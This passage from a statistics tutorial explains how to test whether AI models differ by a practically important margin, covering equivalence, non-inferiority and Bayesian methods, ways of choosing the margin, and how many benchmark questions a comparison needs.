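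This test is one-sided, so at α = 0.05 it gives the same result as checking whether the lower end of a 90% interval is above δ. An analyst who would have reported an important lead for either model has two chances of a false alarm. Testing each direction at 0.025, which is equivalent to using a 95% interval, compensates for this.

The same idea works for leaderboards. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) suggests adding an "indifference margin" to the tests behind a ranking, to test whether systems differ by more than δ instead of whether they differ at all.

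### Why a significant lead of 3 points does not show a lead above 2

The minimum-effect test is still needed when a lead is significant and the estimate is above the threshold. A's lead on 1,000 questions meets both conditions, with an estimate of 3.0 and a threshold of 2. But the significance test only compared the lead with zero, so the true lead could still be below 2 if the estimate is too high.

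If A's true lead is exactly 2 points, it does not exceed the threshold, but this shortcut will wrongly conclude that it does about 35% of the time on 1,000 questions. With that many questions, a gap is significant from about 2.5 points upwards, and sampling error will produce a gap that large in about 35% of samples. If the true lead is only 1.5 points, the shortcut fails about 22% of the time.

More data can make the shortcut worse. On 10,000 questions, a gap of 0.8 points is already significant, so any estimate above 2 passes. If the true lead is exactly 2, the estimate is above 2 half the time. The minimum-effect test keeps the error rate at about 5% for both benchmark sizes.

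The shortcut is still a reasonable way to make a decision that can't wait. If switching wrongly would be as bad for the company as wrongly keeping B, and the company knows nothing else about the models, it should go with the estimate and switch. But it should not claim to have shown that the lead is above 2 points.

### Showing that a cheaper system is good enough

Often nobody needs the new system to be better. If B is much cheaper than A, a company that now uses A may be happy to switch to B as long as B is not worse by 2 points or more. This calls for a non-inferiority test. As Hong and colleagues set it out, $d$ is the candidate's score minus the score of the system it would replace, and the null hypothesis is that $d \le -\delta$. The test statistic is

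$$z = \frac{d + \delta}{SE}$$

If B trails A by 0.9 points on 10,000 questions, $d$ is −0.9, $z = (-0.9 + 2.0)/0.40 = 2.75$ and p ≈ 0.003, so B is non-inferior to A. It is also significantly worse than A. Both results can hold because B is almost certainly worse, but by less than 2 points.

Showing non-inferiority takes less evidence than showing a lead, and the 200 questions are enough to do it at the 0.05 level. A leads by 3.0 points on them, and a test of whether A is non-inferior to B with a margin of 2 points gives $z = 5.0/2.82 \approx 1.77$ and p ≈ 0.038. A company that planned to replace B with a cheaper A, and had chosen this test and level beforehand, could go ahead. The 95% interval still extends past the margin, to −2.5, because its low end corresponds to a stricter test at the 0.025 level.

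This kind of test suits compressed models, which save memory and energy and so only need to be nearly as good as the original. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests q4_K_M, a format that stores each of a model's weights in about four bits, on 542 programming tasks. It allows a loss of 3 percentage points, or about 16 tasks, and tests whether the actual loss is smaller. After Holm's correction for several comparisons, the p-value is below 0.001 for a model with 3 billion parameters, but 0.051 for the models with 1.5 and 7 billion. The results for those two models narrowly fail to rule out a loss of 3 points, but they don't show that compression caused one.

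A developer can also use a non-inferiority test to decide when to stop collecting data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) compares Laya, an open model that chooses among options the user supplies, with Jev, a rival available only through its vendor's interface. Depending on the domain, Laya needed further training on 250 to 8,000 labelled examples to become non-inferior to Jev. On one dataset, LIAR2, no number that Brom tried was enough.

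### Showing that two systems are practically equal

Developers who want to report that two systems perform equally well have an incentive to use small or noisy samples if they rely on an ordinary significance test, because such samples make the test less likely to detect a difference. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini, 2022) describes this incentive for exams that diagnose learning disabilities, whose developers would prefer to find no difference between groups because building a separate version for each group is expensive. Similarly, a lab that wants to announce that its cheap model "matches" an expensive one could test both on 200 questions and report no significant difference (p = 0.29).

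An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least δ in one direction or the other, and the researcher needs enough data to reject it. The standard procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". One test has the null hypothesis that the gap is −δ or lower, and the other that it is δ or higher:

$$z_{\text{lower}} = \frac{g + \delta}{SE}, \qquad z_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\delta - g}{SE}$$

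The systems count as equivalent only if both tests reject, so the TOST p-value is the larger of the two p-values. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports only that one. For the 0.9-point gap on 10,000 questions, $z_{\text{lower}}$ is about 7.2 and $z_{\text{upper}}$ about 2.75, so the TOST p-value is 0.003 and the models are equivalent within 2 points. For the 3-point gap on 200 questions, the TOST p-value is 0.64, so the lab with the cheap model could not claim equivalence.

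TOST gives the same result as checking whether a 90% interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided with α = 0.05, which leaves 5% in each tail. The upper test rejects if $g + 1.645 \times SE$ is below δ, and the lower test rejects if $g - 1.645 \times SE$ is above −δ. Those two values are the ends of the 90% interval. For the 0.9-point gap, the interval is 0.2 to 1.6.

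Running two tests at 5% doesn't double the risk of a false claim, because both tests have to reject. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a short proof based on the fact that two events can't happen together more often than either one happens. If the true gap is 2 points or more, a false claim of equivalence requires the upper test to reject, which happens at most 5% of the time regardless of the lower test's result. An ordinary two-sided test of zero, by contrast, counts a rejection in either direction, so it has to divide its 5% between the two tails. This is why it corresponds to a 95% interval.

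Using the 95% interval to test for equivalence is therefore allowed, but it is stricter than using the 90% interval. Suppose the threshold is 2 points and the gap is 1.3 points on 10,000 questions. The 90% interval ends just below 2.0, and the 95% interval ends at 2.1. The models count as equivalent under TOST at 0.05 (p ≈ 0.040), but the 95% interval is inconclusive.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compares GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of compressing a model to four bits. Singh applied both to the language model Qwen2.5-7B, using five different samples of calibration data, and tested the results on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The average scores were nearly equal, at 74.28% for GPTQ and 73.70% for AWQ, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.24 to 1.34 points, which extends past Singh's threshold of 2 points. Singh points out that this is not the 90% interval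 that TOST requires, and that it does not support a conclusion either way. A 90% interval would be about a sixth narrower, which would put its lower end almost exactly at −2.

A standard error that leaves out a source of variation makes it too easy to claim equivalence. For a lab comparing training methods, including the earlier standard deviation of 1 point between trainings widens the 90% interval for the 0.9-point gap on 10,000 questions to between −1.5 and 3.3 points, so the lab can no longer tell whether the methods are equivalent.

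### Probabilities instead of verdicts

In the Bayesian version, the range from −δ to δ is called the region of practical equivalence, or ROPE. The analyst combines a prior with the data to get a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each gap is after the test, and adds up the probability below, inside and above the region. Benavoli and colleagues propose a default region of one percentage point in each direction for classifiers. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues defend this default in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), arguing that conditions change between test and use, so a very small lead may bring no benefit in practice. They add that there are "no uniquely correct" limits.

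Benavoli and colleagues draw a conclusion when one of the three probabilities exceeds 0.95. They derive this cut-off from the losses assigned to the possible decisions. Suppose a wrong conclusion has a loss of 20 and drawing no conclusion has a loss of 1. A conclusion that is right with probability $P$ has an expected loss of $20(1 - P)$, which is less than 1 only if $P$ is above 0.95. If the loss for a wrong conclusion were 5 instead of 20, the cut-off would be 0.80.

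They applied the rule to five older classifiers on 54 datasets, which gives 540 comparisons of two classifiers on one dataset:

| Significance test against zero | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

More than a quarter of the significant differences were therefore not clearly larger than one point. The rule also classed 74 comparisons as equivalent, meaning the two systems were practically equal, which a test against zero can never show. However, 40 of those came from a single pair, a decision-tree program and a slightly modified version of it. Without that pair, only 34 of 291 non-significant comparisons, or about 12%, were classed as equivalent, because most of the datasets were too small to support that conclusion.

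Researchers differ on how to turn a posterior into a verdict. The psychologist John Kruschke, who popularized the region, takes the narrowest range that holds 95% of the posterior probability and checks whether all of it lies inside or outside the region. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) does the same with a 94% range to test whether stopping an evaluation early changes a model's average score. Six of its nine comparisons were equivalent and three were undecided. Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, prefer to report the probabilities themselves. They argue that the probabilities distinguish a range that barely crosses the limit from one that lies half inside and half outside, while "undecided" covers both.

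### How much the prior matters

The next table gives the three probabilities for A and B under two priors, with δ at 2 points. Under the flat prior, gaps of every size are equally plausible. The sceptical prior is a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, which might suit a lab where most changes to a model have little effect.

| Gap and questions | Flat prior: below, inside, above | Sceptical prior: below, inside, above |
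|---|---|---|
| 3.0 on 1,000 | 0%, 21%, 79% | 0%, 86%, 14% |
| 3.0 on 10,000 | 0%, 1%, 99% | 0%, 6%, 94% |
| 0.9 on 10,000 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| 3.0 on 200 | 4%, 32%, 64% | 1%, 95%, 4% |

With the flat prior, the probabilities match the one-sided p-values, as they do in a test against zero. The minimum-effect test on 1,000 questions gave p ≈ 0.21, so there is about a 21% probability that A's lead is 2 points or less.

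With the sceptical prior, the lead on 1,000 questions goes from probably important to probably negligible. The lead on 10,000 questions now falls just short of the 0.95 cut-off, although the estimate is 3.0 and the whole 95% confidence interval is above 2.

The result on 200 questions is the most worrying. The probability inside the region is slightly above 0.95, so the rule declares A and B practically equivalent, even though the test was small and A was 3 points ahead. The sceptical prior put slightly more than 95% of its probability between −2 and 2 before the test, so the verdict comes almost entirely from the prior. Anyone who claims equivalence on Bayesian grounds should therefore also report how much probability the prior put inside the region.

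### The second-generation p-value

The second-generation p-value summarizes the reading of an interval against δ in one number. Patra and Jha give a formula for it. If $L$ is the length of the confidence interval and $O$ is the length of the part of it between −δ and δ, then

$$p_\delta = \frac{O}{L} \times \max\left(1,\ \frac{L}{4\delta}\right)$$

The first factor is the share of the interval that lies in the negligible range. For the 3-point gap on 1,000 questions, the 95% interval is about 4.9 points wide and about 1.5 points of it lie below 2, so $p_\delta \approx 0.30$. For the 3-point gap on 10,000 questions, $p_\delta$ is 0 because no part of the interval lies in the negligible range. For the 0.9-point gap, $p_\delta$ is 1.

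The second factor matters only when the interval is more than twice as long as the negligible range, whose length is 2δ. On 200 questions, the interval is 11 points long and contains the whole range from −2 to 2. Without the second factor, the result would be 4/11, or about 0.36, which could be mistaken for mild evidence of an important gap. The factor raises it to exactly 0.5, which means the data are uninformative.

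Despite its name, this number is not a p-value or any other kind of probability. With a flat prior, the chance that A's lead is negligible is 21%, not 30%. The formula gives 0.30 because it weights every part of the interval equally, even though gaps near the middle fit the data better than gaps near the ends.

### Guarantees and disagreements

The procedures differ mostly in what they guarantee:

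| Procedure | Condition for a verdict | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-effect test | 90% interval entirely above δ | At most 5% false claims that the lead exceeds δ |
| Non-inferiority test | 90% interval entirely above −δ | At most 5% false claims that the system is good enough |
| Equivalence test (TOST) | 90% interval entirely between −δ and δ | At most 5% false claims of equivalence |
| Region of practical equivalence | More than 95% probability below, inside or above | Probabilities are as good as the prior and the model of the data |
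| Second-generation p-value | Value of 0 or 1 | That of the 95% interval; none for values in between |

The 5% limits are approximate when they come from the normal curve. Like the error rate of a test against zero, they hold only if the study follows its plan. Patra and Jha note that the limits fail if the analyst chooses δ after seeing the data. A Bayesian analysis has no such limit on errors. If the analyst departs from the plan, whether a Bayesian analysis keeps false claims rare depends on the prior and the model of the data.

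With a flat prior, the procedures give different results only in close cases, such as the 1.3-point gap on 10,000 questions. The models count as equivalent under TOST and also under the 0.95 rule, since 96% of the probability is inside the region. Kruschke's rule is inconclusive because the 95% range just crosses 2, and the second-generation p-value is 0.95, not 1. The results differ only because some procedures allow 5% in the tail beyond 2 points and others allow 2.5%. With a few thousand more questions and the same gap, the procedures would agree.

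Changing δ has a much larger effect. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) compares CoupledMamba and SimBaMM, two methods that combine several kinds of data. From the same posterior, the probability that they are practically equivalent is 28% with δ at 0.5 points, 67% at 1 point and 95% at 2 points.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) has an even clearer case, from language models in which a component called a router sends each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the network. The models are scored by their loss, which measures how badly they predict text. Among variants of one type of router, five of the ten pairs are equivalent at δ = 0.02, and all ten are at δ = 0.03.

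To check that the test can also detect a real difference, the paper adds a router of another type. Its loss is 0.033 lower than the best variant's, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. The paper emphasizes that this interval excludes zero, but whether the difference is important depends on which of the paper's three margins we use as δ. The difference is important if δ is 0.02, undecided if it is 0.03, and negligible if it is 0.05.

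## Where a threshold of importance can come from

Researchers and companies mostly base the threshold of importance, δ, on one of five things: the costs of a decision, people's judgements, the proven benefit of an existing system, convention, or the smallest difference their study can detect. For A and B, these methods can give thresholds from 1 point to about 9. The interval for A's lead runs from 0.5 to 5.5 points, so the lead is negligible if the threshold is 9 points, but the data don't settle whether it matters if the threshold is 1 point.

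Campbell (2022), in *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression*, points out that a claim of equivalence means little if the equivalence margin δ is too large, and that a study has hardly any chance of showing equivalence if δ is too small.

### The costs of switching and of errors

The company that uses B could have calculated its threshold of 2 points from the cost of errors and the cost of moving to A. It expects to run 600,000 tasks before it next reviews its choice of model, and each wrong answer costs it $2 on average. Moving to A would cost $12,000 once for testing and software changes, plus 2 cents more per task, for a total of $24,000 over the period. Each percentage point of accuracy prevents 6,000 errors and saves $12,000, so the company breaks even when A's lead is 2 points.

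In general, let $F$ be the one-off cost of switching, $N$ the number of tasks, $c$ the extra cost per task and $L$ the cost of an error. Then

$$\delta = \frac{F/N + c}{L} = \frac{0.02 + 0.02}{2} = 0.02$$

If A's true lead is 3.0 points, the company gains $12,000 by switching. It loses $18,000 if the true lead is at the lower end of the 95% interval and gains $42,000 if it is at the upper end.

The result describes the company as much as the models. Changing one figure at a time gives these thresholds:

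| Change | δ |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 points |
| 300,000 tasks | 3.0 points |
| 6 million tasks | 1.1 points |
| An error costs $1 | 4.0 points |
| An error costs $10 | 0.4 points |
| No one-off cost, because the company is choosing its first model | 1.0 point |

The threshold also depends on which model the company already uses. A company that uses A would save $12,000 in fees by moving to B, but if the move cost $12,000, any loss of accuracy would leave the company worse off.

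The calculation assumes that error rates on the benchmark match error rates in use. Suppose half of the company's tasks are so easy that both models always get them right, and the other half resemble the benchmark. A 3-point lead on the benchmark then shrinks to 1.5 points in use, and the benchmark lead has to reach 4 points before the switch pays for itself. A company can check this assumption by testing both models on a sample of its own tasks.

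It also assumes that the two models' errors cost the same. If A's errors cost $2.20 each and B's cost $2, A's 3-point lead saves about $3,000 instead of $36,000, because the extra $0.20 applies to all 165,000 errors A still makes. A's errors could easily cost more if they were more convincing.

The main weakness of this method is that the cost of an error is often little more than a guess. If a company can only narrow that cost to between $1 and $4, its threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 4 points. It can still decide if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies above 4 points or below 1.

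Researchers who compare training methods rarely have such figures, but they can reason in the same way. Knopov and Shvai use a margin of 0.01 in AUROC to compare two samplers, procedures for generating examples during training. The newer sampler is harder to implement and tune, and they judged that a gain below 0.01 would not justify the extra work. This judgement is harder to check than a dollar figure, but it is at least tied to the decision whether to use the newer sampler.

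### How large a gap has to be before human raters agree

Benchmark scores often stand in for something that people could judge directly, such as whether a translation is good. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) uses such judgments to interpret the automatic scores of machine translation. The best known of these scores is BLEU, which measures how many of a translation's word sequences also occur in a human translation of the same text. For years, researchers relied on rules of thumb about how many BLEU points made an improvement worth publishing. Those rules don't apply to newer scores, such as CometKiwi, which come from neural networks and have quite different scales.

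Kocmi and colleagues had human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems, covering 94 languages. Their dataset extends the one in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021). In that study, both systems in a pair translated the same sentences, and paid bilingual raters scored about 500 sentences from each system from 0 to 100. The raters saw the original text but no reference translation.

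For each pair, the 2024 study checked whether the automatic score and the average human rating favoured the same system. Over all pairs, BLEU agreed with the raters 70.3% of the time and CometKiwi 81.5%. To see how agreement depends on the size of the gap, Kocmi and colleagues sorted the pairs by gap, took the 300 pairs closest to each value and calculated the agreement among them. They then fitted a smooth curve,

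$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\varphi_1}{1 + e^{-\varphi_2 x}}$$

where $x$ is the gap, $\varphi_1$ is the agreement that even very large gaps cannot exceed, and $\varphi_2$ sets how fast the curve rises. Reading the curve backwards gives a threshold for any desired agreement. The table includes chrF, which resembles BLEU but compares sequences of characters:

| Agreement with human raters | BLEU | chrF | CometKiwi |
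|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.53 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.85 |

A gain of 0.85 points on CometKiwi is better evidence of improvement than any gain on BLEU. Unlike p-values, a threshold like this doesn't shrink as the test set grows.

These thresholds are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The fitted curve puts 80% agreement at a BLEU gap of 2.34, but in the underlying groups of 300 pairs, BLEU reaches 80% only at a gap of about 3.5. For CometKiwi the two methods are closer, with 90% agreement at a gap of 0.85 on the curve and about 0.9 in the groups. The BLEU curve is also inaccurate at the low end, where it implies about 44% agreement at a gap of zero instead of the 50% expected by chance.

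The type of comparison matters far more than the choice of curve. A BLEU gain of 2 points agreed with the raters about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time, hardly better than chance, when different teams had built the two systems. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use BLEU to compare unrelated systems. CometKiwi worked for both types of pair. Similarly, a 2-point gain between two versions of one language model may well be more informative than a 2-point gap between models from different companies.

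The thresholds may also become less reliable over time. BLEU agreed with the raters on 73.9% of the pairs from 2019 to 2021 but only 61.3% of those from 2022 and 2023, and CometKiwi's agreement fell from 84.3% to 74.5%. The newer systems may have been closer in quality, though the texts and the rating procedure had also changed. Almost none of the systems were large language models, and Kocmi and colleagues warn that the scores may behave differently on those.

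*MQM-APE* (2024) uses the score gaps with an estimated agreement of at least 95% as thresholds for deciding whether one translation beats another. It calls this 95% confidence, which is misleading because the figure is a rate of agreement in one collection of systems and is unrelated to confidence intervals. Kocmi and colleagues left open whether a gain from 20 to 21 BLEU is as reliable as one from 60 to 61. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) addresses a related problem by calculating a metric's accuracy separately at different levels of translation quality.

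Two recent papers give reasons for caution about replacing human raters with automatic scores or language models. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared nine systems on whole documents. Scores that need no reference translation, a type that includes CometKiwi, spread the systems over only 3% to 6% of their scale, so a small fluctuation can change the ranking. Human ratings of the same systems spanned about 12 points out of 100. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that human annotators generally agreed with each other significantly more than language models agreed with them. The only exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched the human level of agreement on overall scores for Chinese-to-English translations.

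### Noticing a difference and caring about it

Kocmi and colleagues say they aim to find the gap that humans notice, but agreement between automatic scores and human raters on which system is better is a weaker condition. One system nearly always has a higher average rating, even if people can't tell the two apart. In the 2021 study, the ratings differed significantly for only 1,717 of 3,344 pairs. BLEU agreed with the raters on 88.2% of those pairs and 74.6% of all pairs, so some of the apparent errors of automatic scores come from noise in the ratings.

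Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) applied a stricter standard in *Tangled up in BLEU*, counting a gain as real only if human raters found the new system significantly better. BLEU gains of 1 to 2 points, the size most papers reported, met this standard about half the time. Even when two systems were 3 to 5 points apart, raters judged them to be of similar quality in about a quarter of cases. They conclude that a threshold high enough to exclude meaningless improvements would be impractically large, while one low enough to admit every good idea would exclude almost nothing.

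A difference that everybody notices may not matter. Users can easily tell a chatty model from a terse one, but they may get no more work done with one than with the other. If one model gets the dose wrong in one medical leaflet in 2,000 and another never does, the difference matters, but raters who read 500 sentences will probably miss it.

Medical researchers have tried for decades to combine the two conditions. Their minimal important difference is the smallest change in a score that patients perceive as beneficial and that would justify changing their treatment, if side effects and cost allow. Mouelhi, Jouve and colleagues (2020), in *How is the minimal clinically important difference established*, credit this definition to Jaeschke and review 47 studies that estimated such differences for quality-of-life questionnaires.

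Of these studies, 41 used an anchor, a second measure whose meaning is easier to grasp. Patients typically fill in the questionnaire before and after treatment, and also say whether they feel worse, the same, a little better or much better. The researchers then compare the average change in score of patients who feel better with that of patients who feel the same. For lower back pain, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a threshold of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, the point at which patients describe themselves as slightly better rather than the same.

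A company could do this with language models. Its staff would work with several pairs of models whose benchmark gaps are known, and rate the second model in each pair as worse, about the same, slightly better or much better. The typical gap among pairs rated "slightly better" would be a candidate for δ. The company should also ask staff whether they would want to switch to the second model, to cover the other half of the definition.

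The main weakness is that different anchors give different thresholds. Mouelhi and colleagues list back surgery studies that count "slightly better" as an improvement and another that counts only patients who are much improved or completely recovered, so their thresholds were bound to differ. *Approaches for estimating minimal clinically important differences in systemic lupus erythematosus* adds that patients may misremember how they felt before, and that a threshold can be smaller than the questionnaire's random variation. *Minimal Clinically Important Difference of Scales Reported in Stroke Trials* notes that the starting point matters too. This would probably also apply to accuracy, because the share of errors that a 3-point gain removes depends on the starting score.

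### Keeping a share of a proven benefit

When an effective drug already exists, a trial of a new one often cannot give some patients a placebo, because that would deny them effective treatment. The trial compares the new drug with the old one instead. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers how to use such trials as evidence that a drug works. The margin, which is the most by which the new drug may be worse than the old one, has to be small enough that a drug within it is still better than nothing.

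*The Non-Inferiority Margin*, a teaching page, describes the standard two-step justification for a margin. Suppose that in earlier trials the old drug cured 12 percentage points more patients than a placebo, with a 95% interval of 8 to 16. A cautious regulator takes the lower end, 8 points, as the old drug's reliable benefit. This is the margin M1. A new drug that falls short of the old one by 8 points or more might be no better than a placebo. The regulator then decides how much of that benefit the new drug must keep. If it must keep half, the final margin, M2, is 4 points, and the new drug passes if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall lies below 4.

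M1 comes from data, but nothing in the data determines the share to keep. In comments on the FDA's earlier draft, EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, argued that beating M1 should be enough to show that a drug works, which would avoid the "subjective" choice of a share. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the industry complained that M2 was vaguely defined, and the final version gave no new definition. EFSPI is right that M1 is enough to establish that a drug has some effect, but a patient who could have the old drug also wants to know how much benefit they would lose by taking the new one. A draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) likewise lists efficacy compared with a putative placebo and efficacy compared with an existing treatment as separate objectives.

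To use this method for AI systems, a company first needs a counterpart to the placebo, which is whatever it would use without either model. Suppose B replaced an older system and beat it by 10 points on the same kind of questions, with an interval of 7 to 13. M1 is then 7 points, and a replacement for B that must keep at least half of this benefit may score up to 3.5 points lower than B. With a margin of 2 points, the replacement would have to keep about 71% of the benefit.

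A poorly chosen baseline can make the margin too wide to be useful. If the questions have four options and the company takes random guessing as its placebo, B's benefit is more than 40 points, and a replacement could score 20 points lower than B and still pass. But nobody without B would answer at random, so passing doesn't ensure that the replacement keeps any of B's practical benefit.

The benefit also has to be real and still present. Drug regulators rely on placebo-controlled trials and have to assume that the old drug works as well today as it did in those trials. For an AI system, the best equivalent would be an experiment in which some staff use the system and others keep the old procedure. Its result might not hold for long, because the tasks change, the staff learn to work around a model's faults, and the older system may have improved.

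Repeated replacement is a particular danger with AI because new models appear often. If four successive replacements each score just under 2 points below their predecessor, each passes a 2-point test, but together they lose nearly 8 points, more than the 7-point benefit. The company can prevent this by comparing each candidate with B instead of the latest replacement.

### One point, or a fifth of a standard deviation

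Many researchers choose δ by convention. One percentage point of accuracy is a common choice, and Benavoli and colleagues made it the default for their region of practical equivalence. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which studies how often comments on proposed software changes refer to code elsewhere in the project, also bases its threshold on about one percentage point. It uses an odds ratio of 1.15 for each tenfold increase in project size, because a smaller effect would change the share of such comments by less than a point.

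The conversion holds only for rare outcomes. An odds ratio of 1.15 corresponds to about one point when the share is around 8%, but to about three points, almost A's whole lead over B, when the share is near 70%. Copying the odds ratio into a comparison of language models would therefore make the threshold three times as large as intended.

Researchers cannot easily adjust a convention to suit their results, and it makes verdicts from different papers comparable. Conventions work well in the testing of generic drugs, where *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* gives the standard that the 90% interval for the ratio between the two drugs' average levels in the body must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. But that range makes sense only for that measurement. Applied to A's accuracy of 72.5%, it would extend down to an accuracy of 58%, whereas applied to A's error rate of 27.5%, it would extend down only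 to about 66%.

The main weakness of a convention is that it isn't tied to a particular decision. For the company with 600,000 tasks, a lead of 1 point means a loss of $12,000. A justified margin can also become a convention when researchers apply it to another problem. Knopov and Shvai chose a margin of 0.01 based on the effort of adopting a new sampler, then used it, along with 0.02, to compare optimizers and learning rates, which take far less effort to change. On one language task, two learning rates were equivalent at 0.02, but the comparison was undecided at 0.01. Knopov and Shvai acknowledge that which verdict is useful depends on the application.

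A threshold can be set on any benchmark as a fraction of a standard deviation, but its size depends on which standard deviation is used. The usual minimum is a fifth of a standard deviation, because Cohen called an effect of that size small. Mouelhi and colleagues found that medical researchers also use 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations, and they cite advice to treat such values only as support for an anchor. For A and B, a fifth of the standard deviation of the item scores is about 9 points, while a fifth of the 0.3-point standard deviation between repeated passes is 0.06 points.

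Defining δ as a multiple of the sample standard deviation also creates a technical problem, because the threshold then changes with the data, while the hypothesis in a test has to be about the population. Campbell criticises earlier advice by Lakens on this point and gives a corrected test that allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviation. In practice the error is often small. *REACT to NHST* (Izbicki, Cabezas and colleagues, 2023) quotes a later warning from Lakens, who recommends setting thresholds in the original units.

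If δ has no better basis than custom, it helps to tie it to a difference that readers already understand, one of the options Izbicki and colleagues list. On a benchmark, this could be the gap between two successive versions of a familiar model. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* does something similar with its second threshold, under which a difference between AI agents and humans counts only if it is about as large as the entire effect of project size estimated for agents in an earlier round of the study.

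Another precaution is to repeat the analysis with several thresholds. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) uses 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points for eight combinations of model and subject. One of its comparisons does not show equivalence at any threshold, and another shows a positive effect in at least seven of the eight combinations at every threshold. A third shows a positive effect in five combinations at 2.5 points but only two at 10, so its conclusion depends on the threshold. The paper's rule for a positive effect is lenient, though, because the estimate has to reach the threshold but the confidence interval only has to exclude zero.

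### The smallest gap that the study can detect

In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) proposes that researchers who have no theoretical or practical reason for a particular δ can use the smallest effect that their study has enough power to test. With 100 people in each of two groups, δ would be 0.414 standard deviations, because an equivalence test with that δ has 80% power when the true difference is zero.

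Lakens argues that the resources researchers commit to a study already show which effects they care about. Someone willing to test only 100 people per group has implicitly decided not to look for effects much smaller than that sample can detect. The threshold applies only to that researcher, and others who are interested in smaller effects can run a larger study. Lakens also thinks the method exposes weak studies, because a tiny sample leads to a threshold so large that readers can see how little the study rules out. For this to work, he wants the abstract to state the threshold next to any claim of equivalence.

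A related method bases the threshold on the sample size of an earlier study. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn suggested that a replication should test whether the effect is smaller than the one the original study had 33% power to detect. Lakens applies this to a claim that exposure to organic food makes people judge others more harshly. The original study had 21 people per group, which gives a threshold of 0.48 standard deviations. A replication with 184 people found average judgements of 5.25 and 5.22 on a 7-point scale and could reject effects that large. If a paper reported an improved prompt after testing it on 200 questions, and the old and new prompts scored differently on 16% of them, the same rule would give a threshold of about 4.3 percentage points. A smaller true gain could still exist, but the original test could not reliably have found it.

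Knopov and Shvai reject setting δ to the smallest difference a study can detect. They define δ as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision, which does not depend on the size of the study. With enough training runs, a researcher can detect differences far too small to matter, and with too few, they may miss differences that do matter.

The problem is easy to see if A leads B by 3.0 points on benchmarks of three sizes, with the models disagreeing on 16% of the questions each time. Here δ is the smallest threshold at which an equivalence test has 80% power if the models are truly equal:

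| Questions | δ from resources | 90% interval for the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.3 points | −1.6 to 7.6 | negligible |
| 1,000 | 3.7 points | 0.9 to 5.1 | undecided |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 2.3 to 3.7 | important |

The observed lead is the same in every row, but under this rule a lab could use the 200-question result to announce that its cheap model matches A. The rule defeats the purpose of an equivalence test because it gives a lab that wants to claim a match a reason to keep its benchmark small.

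Lakens would answer that "equivalent to within 8.3 points" impresses nobody. This is fair as long as the number stays attached to the claim, but a short announcement of a new model may leave it out. He also offers the smallest detectable gap as a threshold only where no practical limit exists, and prefers bounds based on theory or on costs and benefits. A company choosing a model nearly always has some practical limit, even if it is rough, so Knopov and Shvai's rule fits better. A researcher with no basis for a threshold can still report the smallest detectable gap as a measure of the study's precision, along with a confidence interval that readers can compare with their own thresholds.

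## How many items and runs a threshold demands

The company with the 2-point threshold tested A and B on 1,000 questions and still couldn't tell whether A's lead was large enough. It could have foreseen this, because anyone with a threshold δ and a rough idea of how often two models disagree can calculate how many questions the comparison needs.

### How 2 points become 3,100 questions

A gap is significant at the 0.05 level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true gap in a roughly normal curve, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, that point has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the true gap has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If Δ is the true gap and the models disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ questions, the standard error is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, and

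$$\Delta = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad n = \frac{7.85\,d}{\Delta^2}$$

The first formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that would be significant 80% of the time with a given number of questions. If A and B disagree on 16% of 1,000 questions, it is about 3.5 points. The second formula gives the number of questions needed to detect a chosen gap. A 2-point gap needs about 3,100. Raising the power from 80% to 90% changes the 0.84 in the formula to 1.28 and increases the number to about 4,200.

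Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of $n$. Detecting a lead of 1 point takes about 12,600 questions, and detecting a lead of half a point takes about 50,000.

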